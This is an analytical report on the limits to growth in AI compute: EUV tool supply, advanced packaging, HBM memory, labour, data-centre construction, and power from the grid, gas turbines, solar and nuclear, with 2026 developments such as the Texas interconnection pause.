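It starts with the wafers in one gigawatt of Rubin chips, which are 55,000 at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory. On each EUV pass, the tool prints one layer of the chip's pattern across the wafer. A 3 nm wafer needs about 20 passes, which makes 1.1 million for the gigawatt, and the 5 nm and memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Patel assumes that a tool processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

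75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year

Two million passes therefore keep about 3.4 tools busy for a year, which he rounds to 3.5.

Patel counts 250 to 300 EUV tools already in use. He adds deliveries of 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700. Since it takes 3.5 tools to make a gigawatt of chips each year, 700 tools could make 200 GW a year. This is annual output, not the total AI compute the world could have by 2030. Patel compares it with the 52 GW a year that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants, and says Altman would be taking a quarter of the chips.

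The tools could make 200 GW a year if all of them made AI chips, which Patel says won't happen. If AI got half, the output would be 100 GW. The estimate is also proportional to the assumed speed of 75 wafers an hour, so if tools averaged 100, the same 700 would make a third more chips. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives the rated speed of ASML's current model as at least 195 wafers an hour, which upgrades can raise to 230. At 220 an hour, a gigawatt would need about 1.2 tools. Real speeds are lower than rated ones because many layers need a larger dose of light than the rating assumes, and many of the tools in use are older and slower. Patel's figure of 75 may well be realistic, but he doesn't say how he arrived at it.

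ASML's plans already exceed part of the estimate. In July, ASML (2026) announced that it could make about 65 standard EUV tools that year, planned to raise this capacity by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) puts this at roughly 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028, compared with the 44 that ASML shipped in 2025. In March, Patel had expected slightly more than 100 a year by the end of the decade, even if suppliers expanded very aggressively. With the 2028 increase, ASML would reach that level about two years sooner.

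The effect on the number of tools in use is smaller than one might expect. The table starts from 275 tools, the middle of Patel's range. Its figures for 2029 and 2030 are based on an assumed 110 deliveries a year from ASML, which hasn't published plans for those years.

| Year | New EUV tools | Tools in use at year's end | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 24% |
| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 25% |
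| 2028 | 110 | 535 | 26% |
| 2029 | 110 | 645 | 21% |
| 2030 | 110 | 755 | 17% |

At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, 755 tools could make about 216 GW of AI chips a year, only 8% more than Patel's figure. Tools last for many years, so most of those in use in 2030 will be ones ASML delivered before 2029. For 1,000 to be in use by the end of 2030, ASML would have to deliver more than 230 a year in 2029 and 2030, over twice its planned rate for 2028.

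By October, ASML no longer thought its plans were sufficient. dpa-AFX's *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026) quotes Fouquet saying that planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers". KSL reports that ASML may find room for perhaps a dozen more tools in 2028. In September, ASML began a large expansion near its headquarters, but CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that the first phase won't be complete until 2029.

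Patel and ASML disagree about why production can't grow faster. Patel thinks the suppliers are the limit. Each tool needs about 18 extremely precise mirrors from the German company Zeiss, which he thinks has fewer than a thousand people working on them. Fouquet told investors in October that neither Zeiss nor ASML's other suppliers were the limit. Sterling reports in *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools* that analysts at the bank JPMorgan said much the same after meeting ASML's finance chief in September, and that they named the speed at which ASML assembles the machines as the limit. ASML has an interest in reassuring investors, but its ability to raise its plans so much within a few months suggests that its suppliers had more room to increase output than Patel believed. The July increases also fit into ASML's existing buildings, so it doesn't have to wait until about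 2029 for a new site.

Chipmakers can also get more output from each EUV tool. Upgrading a tool from 195 to 230 wafers an hour raises its output by 18% without taking up more cleanroom space. A model due in early 2027 will process 260 an hour, 13% more than today's best. The industry's EUV capacity can therefore grow somewhat faster than the number of tools.

ASML once planned to have capacity for 90 EUV tools a year by 2025 or 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*. It shipped 48 in 2025, including a few of a newer, more precise type called High-NA. Capacity announced several years ahead can therefore be almost twice the eventual output. The gap doesn't show that ASML was unable to build 90, because shipments also depend on orders. Weak demand is a smaller risk for the current plan, at least in its first year, because 2027 is nearly sold out.

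Chipmakers could also avoid EUV by using older 7 nm lines, which can print chips with an earlier kind of lithography. This is slow, because a 7 nm chip takes up to 34 patterning steps without EUV and nine with it, according to Tom's Hardware. Patel thinks it could happen if compute becomes valuable enough, but he expects the chips to perform much worse than their raw speed suggests. AI models run on many chips at once, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within them, so spreading the same work over more, weaker chips slows it down. As evidence, he says that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can be about 20 times as fast as the older Hopper chips at running certain models. But Nvidia makes both on closely related processes, as Patel acknowledges, so most of that improvement must have come from better design and networking. Engineers could bring some of that improvement to a new 7 nm chip.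 Older lines could probably help in a severe shortage, though their chips would use a lot of electricity.

### Advanced packaging

Packaging has grown faster than any other part of the chip supply chain. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry estimates for the end of each year from 2023 to 2025. For later years, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of a report by the Taiwanese outlet TechNews, puts capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. TSMC has not confirmed either number.

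| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth factor per year | Wafers a month added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 (2.2–3.1) | 23,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 (1.6–2.1) | 32,500 |
| 2026 | about 130,000 | 1.9 (1.7–2.0) | 60,000 |
| 2028 | about 260,000 | 1.4 | 65,000 |

The main growth factors and the additions use the middle of each range, and the bracketed figures use the extremes. Percentage growth falls from about 160% in 2024 to about 40% a year after 2026, while absolute additions rise at first and then level off at 60,000 to 65,000 a year. If a modeller continued 2025's percentage growth through 2028, they would predict almost 500,000 wafers a month, nearly twice the reported plan. Continuing 2026's additions instead would give a figure very close to the plan.

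TSMC may be able to build packaging lines faster than this slower growth suggests. Packaging is simpler than making the chips, and Patel lists it among the shorter lead times in the supply chain, though he gives no figure. Chiam and colleagues explain that TSMC plans its packaging around the number of 3 nm wafers it expects to have, because extra lines would stand idle without chips to package. They also point out that other firms can do some of the work. TSMC has sent packaging to the contractors ASE and Amkor before, and Google and Amazon are starting to use a competing process from Intel.

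In March, Chiam and colleagues thought that the packaging shortage was easing, but in September Chen found that CoWoS packaging was still in short supply. Even so, packaging is probably the part of the supply chain that the industry could expand most quickly if it became the bottleneck again.

The number of AI chips also grows more slowly than the number of CoWoS wafers as packages get larger. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, joins four large processor dies in one package, twice as many as Blackwell. Each package therefore takes up more of the wafer but does more computation.

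### High-bandwidth memory

An AI processor can work only as fast as data reaches it, and HBM delivers data much faster than ordinary memory. Patel compares how much data each can deliver through about 13 millimetres of a processor's edge. A stack of HBM4, the type that Rubin uses, delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary memory would deliver between 64 and 128 gigabytes a second, or 20 to 40 times less, so a processor that relied on it would be idle most of the time.

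To reach this speed, HBM uses about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same amount of data, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4. One reason is that thousands of vertical connections run through every chip in the stack, taking up space that could otherwise store data. Another is that manufacturers stack 8 or 12 memory chips, and one bad chip or connection can spoil the whole stack. If each of twelve layers had a 2% chance of failing, more than a fifth of the stacks would be useless.

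HBM therefore uses a much larger share of the industry's capacity than its share of memory bits. Figures in Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM accounts for about 9% of the memory bits that buyers want in 2026. If each bit of HBM takes three to four times the wafer area of a bit of other memory, HBM would occupy roughly 22–28% of the wafers.

The same ratio makes phones and PCs a poor source of extra HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. If manufacturers used the wafers for HBM instead, they would get only a third or a quarter as many bits, enough for about 20–27% of HBM demand. Manufacturers also have less reason to switch than before, since the shortage has made ordinary memory about as profitable as HBM.

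It isn't clear how far consumer demand will fall. Chiam and colleagues expect a drop of 10–15% in 2026 and think memory makers have already planned for it. Patel projects a much steeper fall in smartphone sales, from about 1.1 billion phones a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027. Most of the lost sales would be cheaper phones, which contain less memory, so the share of phone memory freed would be smaller than the share of sales lost.

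Growth in HBM supply is hard to measure in physical units. Micron estimated the market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but this 94% growth includes changes in price. Each AI chip also needs more memory than before. Rubin has 50% more than the original Blackwell, and Rubin Ultra will have about four times as much as Rubin. If HBM output doubled and each chip needed 50% more, manufacturers could supply only a third more chips.

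Memory makers have few empty cleanrooms because they stopped building fabs when they were losing money in 2023. They began again only after prices rose, and Patel says the new fabs take two years to build. He expects no meaningful new capacity from them until late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, memory makers are fitting more machines into existing fabs, and Micron has bought a finished fab in Taiwan from a maker of older chips. Memory makers can also move to newer processes that store more data on each wafer, but this means installing different machines in lines that are already running.

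ASML's order book suggests the later expansion will be large. In July it expected sales of its systems to memory makers to grow by more than 75% in 2026, compared with over 25% for makers of advanced processors. According to StatementDog, Fouquet said memory makers were planning several very large fabs that would open in phases over the coming years. These fabs will compete with processor fabs for EUV tools. By Patel's arithmetic, 0.9 million EUV passes per gigawatt go to wafers other than 3 nm, and most of those passes are already for memory, so relieving the memory shortage will bring the EUV limit closer.

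### Skilled workers

Fabs and tool factories also need people with rare skills, whom the industry can't train quickly. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt identified skilled labour as the bottleneck to growth in AI chip manufacturing over a decade. They concluded that manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to provide a total of 10^36 computing operations by 2034. They think this makes some scenarios in which AI soon transforms the world less likely, but they still consider a large expansion of chip production plausible.

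This limit is extremely loose compared with the other links. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so about three trillion of them would have to run for ten years to reach 10^36 operations. With servers and cooling, each H100 draws about 1.75 kilowatts, so Patel's 200 GW a year would power about 110 million H100s a year, or a little over a billion in a decade. Even if the average chip were fifty times as efficient as an H100, the total would still fall short by a factor of more than fifty. The supply of EUV tools would hold chip production far below the level that Negele and colleagues rule out.

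Labour could still slow the build-out at particular points. Jacobs reports in *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year* that ASML is spending more on hiring and training engineers but faces a shortage of workers in the Netherlands. If assembly speed limits ASML, as JPMorgan's analysts believe, a shortage of trained assemblers may be part of the reason. The engineers who raise yields at TSMC are also hard to replace, since much of what they know comes from years of work on earlier processes. Such teams face the same training limit as the bakery's staff. Nobody seems to have published a figure for that limit, so modellers can't yet include it in a scenario.

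### Lead times and growth rates

The growth rates below do not measure computing power. The figures for packaging after 2025 are unconfirmed, and those for fabs and the stock of EUV tools combine estimates from different sources.

| Link | Time to expand | Recent growth | Plans and outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced fabs | 3–5 years for a new site, less in an existing cleanroom | About 20% a year in wafers, 2022–2025 | TSMC short of 3 nm capacity until about 2028 |
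| 3 nm wafers moved from phones and PCs to AI | Months | AI's share just under 60% in 2026 | 86% in 2027, then at most 16% more |
| EUV tools | Months to assemble and install each tool, new ASML site from 2029 | Deliveries up 48% in 2026, tools in use up about 24% | Deliveries up 30% in 2027 and possibly 30% or more in 2028 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | Shorter than for fabs, no firm figure | 2.6-fold in 2024, 1.9-fold in 2025 | 1.9-fold in 2026, then about 1.4-fold a year to 2028 |
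| HBM | About 2 years to build a new fab | Market value up 94% in 2025 | First meaningful new fabs in late 2027 or 2028 |

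## How fast can power and data centres be built?

Builders can finish a large data centre in one to two years, much faster than a chipmaker can build a new fab. Getting power to it often takes longer. In several American cities a new grid connection takes seven to ten years, and a large gas turbine ordered today will arrive in 2030 or later. AI companies have kept growing largely by building where power is already available or generating it on site.

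### From empty land to running servers

A developer first needs land and permits for zoning, construction and, if the site will burn gas, air pollution. The local utility studies whether the grid can carry the extra load, and builds new lines if it can't. At the site, transformers in a substation lower the voltage to a usable level, and switchgear disconnects faulty circuits. Crews put up the building and install the cooling and electrical systems. They then test everything together, a step called commissioning, before the servers can run.

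Construction takes 12 to 18 months, according to Sims in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay by a podcaster and a researcher at the AI Futures Project, allows about two years for a site of a gigawatt or more. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) give times for the grid connection and the electrical equipment in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, published by SemiAnalysis.

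| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Air permit for on-site gas power | 5 months planned, at least 8 after a delay, at one New Mexico site |
| Grid connection | 7–10 years in several US cities |
| Transformers and switchgear | Over a year for most items, 3–4 years for some large makers' main products |
| Large gas turbines | Delivery slots now on sale are for 2030–2032 |
| Building | 12–18 months, about 2 years for a gigawatt |
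| Fitting out, from finished roof to first servers | About 5 months (Epoch AI's assumption) |

Developers run many of these steps at the same time, so the total time depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. Suppose a developer applies for a grid connection that takes five years, orders transformers that take three, and starts a building that takes 18 months, all on the same day. The site opens after five years, and halving the construction time would not open it sooner. If the developer finds a site that already has power, it opens after three years, when the transformers arrive. If transformers are also in stock, it opens after 18 months, and this is the only case in which faster construction would help.

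Long waits for cheap parts can delay an entire data centre. Batteries, transformers and circuit breakers make up less than 10% of a data centre's cost, according to Dir.bg's *Почти половината нови центрове за данни в САЩ са пред отлагане*, which summarises a Bloomberg article. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of three to five years for one type of bushing, an insulated fitting inside large transformers. New factories for such equipment take two to three years to start production. Hitachi Energy announced a transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025 and does not expect to open it until 2028.

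Published build times also differ because they are measured from different starting points and cover sites of different sizes. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data-centre industry, found that good builders finished large projects in under a year. But a typical new data centre then drew about 20 megawatts (MW), a sixtieth of OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the process can take more than four years from the purchase of the land. Epoch AI's figure of under two years for the largest sites starts from empty land, so it may leave out years of earlier work on permits and power.

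One New Jersey project illustrates that a data centre's shell is easier to speed up than its equipment supply and cooling. In March 2025, the developer DataOne planned to deliver a 50 MW building for the cloud company Nebius in four months, using prefabricated parts. The shell went up very quickly, but suppliers delivered equipment late and the cooling took much longer to install than the walls. Satellite images suggest that half the building was ready in October and the rest in January or February 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider the total of 10 to 11 months very fast for the industry.

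### Power from the grid

American electricity demand barely grew for two decades, and data centres expanded by taking over power supplies from closed factories. According to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, Google's first data centre stood across from a former aluminium plant. Many of the best sites are now gone, so this source of quick growth is running out, as is the supply of wafers that can be diverted from phones. New power plants also have to wait for a grid connection, which takes more than five years for a large plant.

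Some spare capacity remains because utilities build their grids for the few hours of highest demand. The same essay describes a Duke University study that found 76 GW would become available if data centres cut their consumption 0.25% of the time, or roughly 22 hours a year. During those hours, a data centre could shut down or switch to batteries and generators. This looks like a very good trade for an AI company, because waiting one extra year for an uninterrupted supply would lose it as many hours as 400 years of such cuts.

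The 76 GW is an upper limit, and companies can use it only once. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that it would cover growth from 2026 to 2028 in optimistic AI scenarios. A local grid may have room for 100 MW but rarely for a gigawatt, so using all 76 GW could take some 760 sites, each with its own permits. Such sites suit inference better than training. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates training as hard to move because thousands of chips have to work in step, while companies can spread inference over several places more easily.

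Texas already requires some flexibility. Under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, grid companies must cut off new large users that are not critical before they black out other customers in an emergency, according to POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. The law doesn't by itself give data centres a faster connection in return.

### Gas turbines

A company that can't wait for a grid connection can generate its own power, usually from gas. In August, Jaffe (2026) put the backlogs of the three largest gas turbine makers at 116 GW for GE Vernova, 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi. These total 220 GW, although the companies may not count reservations in the same way. GE Vernova had shipped 3 GW in the latest quarter and signed contracts for 20 GW.

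GE Vernova's queue of orders and reservations has grown very quickly. The company reported 62 GW in September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) and 83 GW at the end of that year. By October 2026 it expected to end the year with at least 130 GW, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger*. It is also expanding its factories and wants them to produce 30 GW a year by 2030. MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* reports that about 80% of the new equipment will be in place by the end of 2027, and that each new machine needs another 6 to 12 months to reach its planned output.

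If the 3 GW quarter was typical, GE Vernova now makes about 12 GW of turbines a year and would have to increase output by about 26% a year to reach 30 GW in 2030. At that pace, it would finish its 116 GW backlog in the second half of 2031. This fits with *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026), which reported in July that the company was taking reservations for 2031. The long wait for a turbine is therefore mostly a queue caused by a ramp limit on the factories, and it would shrink if they could expand faster or if other customers dropped out. Turbine makers are wary of expanding too far because an earlier boom ended badly for them.

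AI companies won't get all of these turbines. Data-centre operators make up about a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 buyers, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*. Their share of the gigawatts may be quite different, and utilities also buy turbines to supply data centres. As with wafers, AI companies could raise their share by outbidding other buyers, but only those who haven't yet secured a place in the queue.

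A turbine also needs fuel and a permit. Oracle and the developer STACK planned two gas power plants for a large campus in New Mexico, and asked for permission to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from each, the level above which stricter rules apply. State officials replied that the plants might emit as much as 521 and 388 tons a year. After receiving about 7,155 public comments, the officials postponed their decision from April to July 2026.

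Oracle gave up on the turbines in April and chose fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 37 tons. The change made little difference to the schedule because the campus still depended on a single new gas pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross public land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029, although Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027.

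### Engines, solar and nuclear

Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders, as a car engine burns petrol. Each produces between a few megawatts and about 20, so a gigawatt takes at least fifty. They are built on different production lines from large turbines, so they add to the supply, and a site can start running when the first few arrive. But they need the same pipelines and air permits as turbines.

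Solar panels are cheap and plentiful, but on average they produce only 15–25% of their rated power. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that a 1 GW data centre running only on solar power would need 4 to 7 GW of panels, and many batteries to cover nights and winters. China makes about 1,000 GW of panels a year, enough for roughly 140 to 250 GW of steady power. American factories make 20 GW a year, enough for 3 to 5 GW of steady power, and they use imported cells.

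Installing the panels is the harder part. The essay estimates that powering one gigawatt of data centre would take 20,000 acres and 30,000 workers if the panels turn to follow the sun. Fixed panels might need only 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers, because crews can pack them more closely and install them faster. Each fixed panel produces less electricity, but buying more panels costs less than waiting for a slower installation.

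Nuclear plants are cheap to run but slow and expensive to build. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took about ten years from the start of construction to commercial operation. A reactor ordered in 2026 would probably not supply power for compute before the mid-2030s. Restarting a closed reactor is faster, but few are in good enough condition. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that Microsoft is supporting restarts.

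| Source of power | Lead time | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| New grid supply | Over 5 years for a large power plant to connect, 7–10 years for data centres in several cities | Depends on the region |
| Spare grid capacity, with cuts at peak times | Shorter, since the lines already exist | 76 GW in total |
| Large gas turbines | Slots on sale for 2030–2032 | GE Vernova: about 12 GW a year now, 30 GW planned for 2030 |
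| Reciprocating engines | No firm figure | No firm figure |
| Solar with batteries | Depends mostly on land and labour | Panels for 140–250 GW of steady power a year from China, 3–5 GW from the US |
| Nuclear | About 10 years for recent US reactors | Little before the mid-2030s |

### Colossus in 122 days

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it built the first phase of Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, in 122 days. That is three to six times as fast as the usual one to two years. But xAI didn't start from empty land. It retrofitted an existing warehouse, as Knuhtsen and colleagues note, and so skipped the construction of the shell. It also generated power on site while others waited for the grid.

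xAI's 122 days are most fairly compared with the 150 days that Epoch AI assumes for fitting out an ordinary building, which means xAI saved about a month. This slightly understates xAI's speed, because the 122 days cover the whole first phase and not just the first servers. Still, most of the difference from a normal project came from the steps that xAI skipped.

Other companies can copy this only if they find a large empty building, a gas supply and officials willing to allow generators. They also need electrical equipment at short notice. Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI probably buys transformers and circuit breakers from the Chinese maker Sieyuan, which would help it avoid the long American queues. A forecaster who uses 122 days as the lead time for new capacity is assuming that such sites never run out.

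### Construction workers

More than 5,000 people worked on the 1.2 GW site in Abilene. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* scales this up to 100 GW:

5,000 / 1.2 × 100 ≈ 417,000 workers

The 417,000 workers are only 5% of the about 8 million construction workers in the United States, but the work needs unusually many specialists. If a quarter of the 417,000 were electricians, data centres would employ 13% of the country's roughly 800,000 electricians.

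Having 100 GW of data centres under construction at once requires 417,000 workers. How much they finish each year depends on how long each site takes; if it takes two years, they finish 50 GW a year. At that rate, the 20 GW that SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel expects American data centres to add in 2026 would need about 167,000 workers. Neither worker count includes the people who build power plants and transmission lines or make the equipment.

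Knuhtsen and colleagues expect high wages to draw enough workers from other construction for the next few years. They report that builders at Abilene already pay inflated wages and provide housing. Builders also increasingly use prefabricated modules, which shift work from the site to a factory. A labour shortage therefore seems more likely to raise costs and delay remote sites than to stop national growth, at least at the current pace.

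### Can the industry grow faster than 40% a year?

In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated that the world's data-centre capacity was unlikely to grow by more than 40% a year, even if demand for AI surged. They cited scarce grid capacity, a lack of suitable sites and the variety of equipment a data centre needs. When demand jumped during the Covid-19 pandemic, electrical equipment took 40 to 50 weeks to arrive. They called this part of their work speculative and thought a chip shortage might slow growth first.

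AI's use of power has since grown much faster than 40%. Dividing Epoch AI's 2.6-fold yearly growth in compute by the 1.4-fold gain in computation per watt gives growth of about 86% a year in power. But the estimate by Pilz and Heim covers all data centres, and AI was a small part of the total in 2023.

Pilz and Heim estimate that the industry consumed an average of 45 GW in 2023 and was growing by 10% a year, measured in money. AI chips had a capacity of about 30 GW by the end of 2025, or about 21 GW of average consumption at 70% use. The table combines these figures in a rough calculation that continues both trends, assuming that everything except AI kept growing at 10% a year.

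| End of year | AI (GW) | Everything else (GW) | Total (GW) | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 21 | 57 | 78 | – |
| 2026 | 39 | 63 | 102 | 30% |
| 2027 | 72 | 69 | 141 | 39% |
| 2028 | 135 | 76 | 211 | 49% |

The total grew by about 25% a year from 2023 to 2025, well below the estimated limit. This is consistent with the estimate, but mostly because AI started small. If AI's use of power keeps growing by 86% a year, the whole industry will have to grow by about 40% in 2027 and by more in 2028. Growth in those years will show whether the estimate holds, unless a shortage of wafers or memory slows AI first.

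Growth can be uneven even below that limit, as American construction figures show. Business Report's *Is America's data center boom slowing down?* cites the property firm CBRE's finding that capacity under construction fell from 6.35 GW at the end of 2024 to 5.99 GW a year later. Permits, zoning and power caused growing delays, and developers moved to places with more land, such as Louisiana and Texas. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that construction then rose to a record in the first half of 2026.

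### Did half of the planned American capacity slip?

In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate predicted that 30–50% of the data centres planned for that year in the United States would be late. It had counted 140 projects totalling at least 16 GW, of which only about 5 GW was under construction. Since construction takes 12 to 18 months, a project that had not started was very unlikely to open by December. Semafor reported that 26% of 110 projects planned for 2025 were late, and that developers had quietly changed the dates of another 10%.

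Citing the figures, Bloomberg reported on 1 April that developers had announced about 12 GW for 2026 but were building only a third of it, and that nearly half might open late or not at all. It blamed a shortage of electrical equipment and American dependence on Chinese suppliers. Other outlets then ran headlines saying that developers had cancelled half of all data centres.

Knuhtsen and colleagues replied in June that Sightline had counted the wrong projects. Their satellite images showed that the two largest cloud companies were building more than 5 GW, not counting anything by independent developers. They argued that many of the supposedly late projects had never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. One developer had promised the first 300 MW of a 5 GW campus for that year, but images showed no work on the land.

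Sightline's numbers support part of this criticism. If only 5 of 16 GW was under construction and nothing else could open in time, more than two thirds of the capacity would be late. Sightline predicted that 30–50% would be late, so it presumably knew that some projects were further along than its count showed.

SemiAnalysis, however, sells a competing forecast, and its evidence doesn't justify its confident tone. Knuhtsen and colleagues stress that over six months their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centres that the cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for rented ones. That stability doesn't show that the forecast is accurate. They also say they successfully predicted that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW running by the end of 2026, but in June this prediction could be checked only against the company's own guidance, which it matched.

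Later deliveries offer some support for SemiAnalysis. By 10 September, Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, which Epoch AI converts to 618 MW (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*). Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November, though Oracle hasn't confirmed this. Abilene is only one site, and it had a customer and equipment long before most of the projects on Sightline's list. A full national count of what opened in 2026 would be much better evidence.

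Both sides could be right, because half of all announced capacity can slip while the projects with land, permits and power open roughly on time. Announcements are therefore a poor guide to the ramp limit in a scenario. Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as serious once it has at least two of land, permits and power, and modellers could use a similar test.

### The Texas pause

Texas has attracted much of the build-out because it has cheap gas and plenty of land. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting for a connection to the state's main grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped its first group study of large users and stopped approving the start-up of new data centres of 75 MW or more. In September, Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres, as DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reported.

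The state resumed the permits on 16 November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* notes that there was still no public sign of ERCOT lifting the pause on grid connections. Some news reports nonetheless treated the freeze as over. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December, and the state's utility commission plans to discuss them a week later. A new pause could also follow, because the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on data centres, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

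The pause is smaller than the size of the queue suggests. Developers had asked for 474 GW, more than five times the Texas grid's record demand, but many requests are speculative, and some developers file several for the same project. In September, ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects with 66.4 GW in its top group and excluded 373 projects with 302.2 GW from the first study. Even 66.4 GW is about 73% of the state's record demand, so ERCOT could not connect it all quickly even without a pause. The research firm BNEF estimates that the audit could delay 49.8 GW and cost developers up to $15 billion (reported in Sonal Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

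The order also has gaps. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that about 50 Texas counties lie outside ERCOT's region, and that data centres that generate all their own power may not need ERCOT's approval. Epoch AI estimates that two buildings at Abilene started up three months into the pause. A long pause would therefore probably push developers towards on-site gas and other states, increasing demand for turbines.

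### Do chips or power limit AI compute now?

There is good evidence that chips and power are both in short supply. 3 nm wafers and memory are scarce. According to Vincent, vacant capacity in the main American data-centre markets has fallen to 1.4% of 10.9 GW, which is about 150 MW, or one and a half buildings at Abilene. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova's average price per kilowatt is on course to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, which suggests that buyers urgently need generators.

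The most direct test would compare the number of chips in storage for lack of powered space with the amount of powered space that has no chips yet, but companies rarely publish either figure. The low vacancy rate is only a partial substitute, because customers may rent space long before their chips arrive.

Chip supply probably limits the growth of the world's AI compute in 2026 more than power does, because companies can move chips but can't easily move power. If a site in Virginia opens late, its chips can go to a site in Ohio or Norway. The delay costs the owner money, but it reduces the world's compute only if no other site has room. An extra powered site doesn't increase TSMC's output. Companies also have a strong reason to secure power early, because idle chips are far more expensive than idle generators. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that chips make up 60–70% of a data centre's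 cost and power generation about 7%.

Power is nevertheless the binding constraint in many places. Pilz and Heim reported that by 2023, Ireland, Singapore, Amsterdam and parts of Virginia had all temporarily paused new data centres because their grids were full. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds capacity much faster, but it has trouble making enough advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory, so even unlimited power would leave a Chinese company short of compute. In the United States, a company with unlimited chips would soon run out of places to power them.

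Power could become the binding constraint by about 2030, once new fabs relieve the shortage of chips. Dylan Patel's estimate of EUV tool supply implies that chipmakers could produce about 100 GW of AI chips a year by then if AI got half of the tools' output. GE Vernova plans to make 30 GW of turbines a year by 2030. If Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi grew in proportion to their backlogs, the three companies would make about 57 GW a year, which AI would have to share with other buyers. The Duke study's 76 GW of spare grid capacity would cover less than one year of such chip production. Power will then be the binding constraint unless solar power, engines and new grid connections grow enough to fill the gap.

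## Can money and urgency speed up the build-out?

Money has already sped up the build-out, but its effect is slow. More spending leads suppliers to build more factories at the same time, but does much less to shorten the time each one takes. Suppliers also hesitate to build because they would be left with idle factories if AI demand fell. A surge in spending therefore adds little compute within two years but can add a great deal within five.

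### The case for elastic supply

Economists call supply elastic when a higher price brings much more output. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, by Dwarkesh Patel (not SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel) and Romeo Dean, argues that the supply of AI compute is more elastic than it looks, because AI companies and chip designers have far more money than their suppliers spend on new capacity.

The essay puts Nvidia's earnings for 2025 at about $100 billion. That is roughly what TSMC, its supplier, spent on capex in the three years to 2025, which came to $101 billion according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Patel and Dean also estimate that Nvidia made $200 billion of sales from fabs and machines that cost about $6 billion a year. They get the $6 billion by spreading $150 billion of TSMC capex over five years and assigning Nvidia a fifth of it, in line with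 the share of TSMC's capacity it used. The estimate leaves out memory and TSMC's running costs, so it is a poor guide to Nvidia's margins, but it shows that fabs are cheap compared with the chips they make.

Gas turbines are a similar case. The three largest makers expected to sell about 100 GW of turbines for $100 billion over five years, and their combined capex is about $5 billion a year. If AI companies paid $200 billion for those turbines instead, the extra $100 billion would equal 20 years of that capex. Buyers could afford this because power generation is only about 7% of a data centre's cost.

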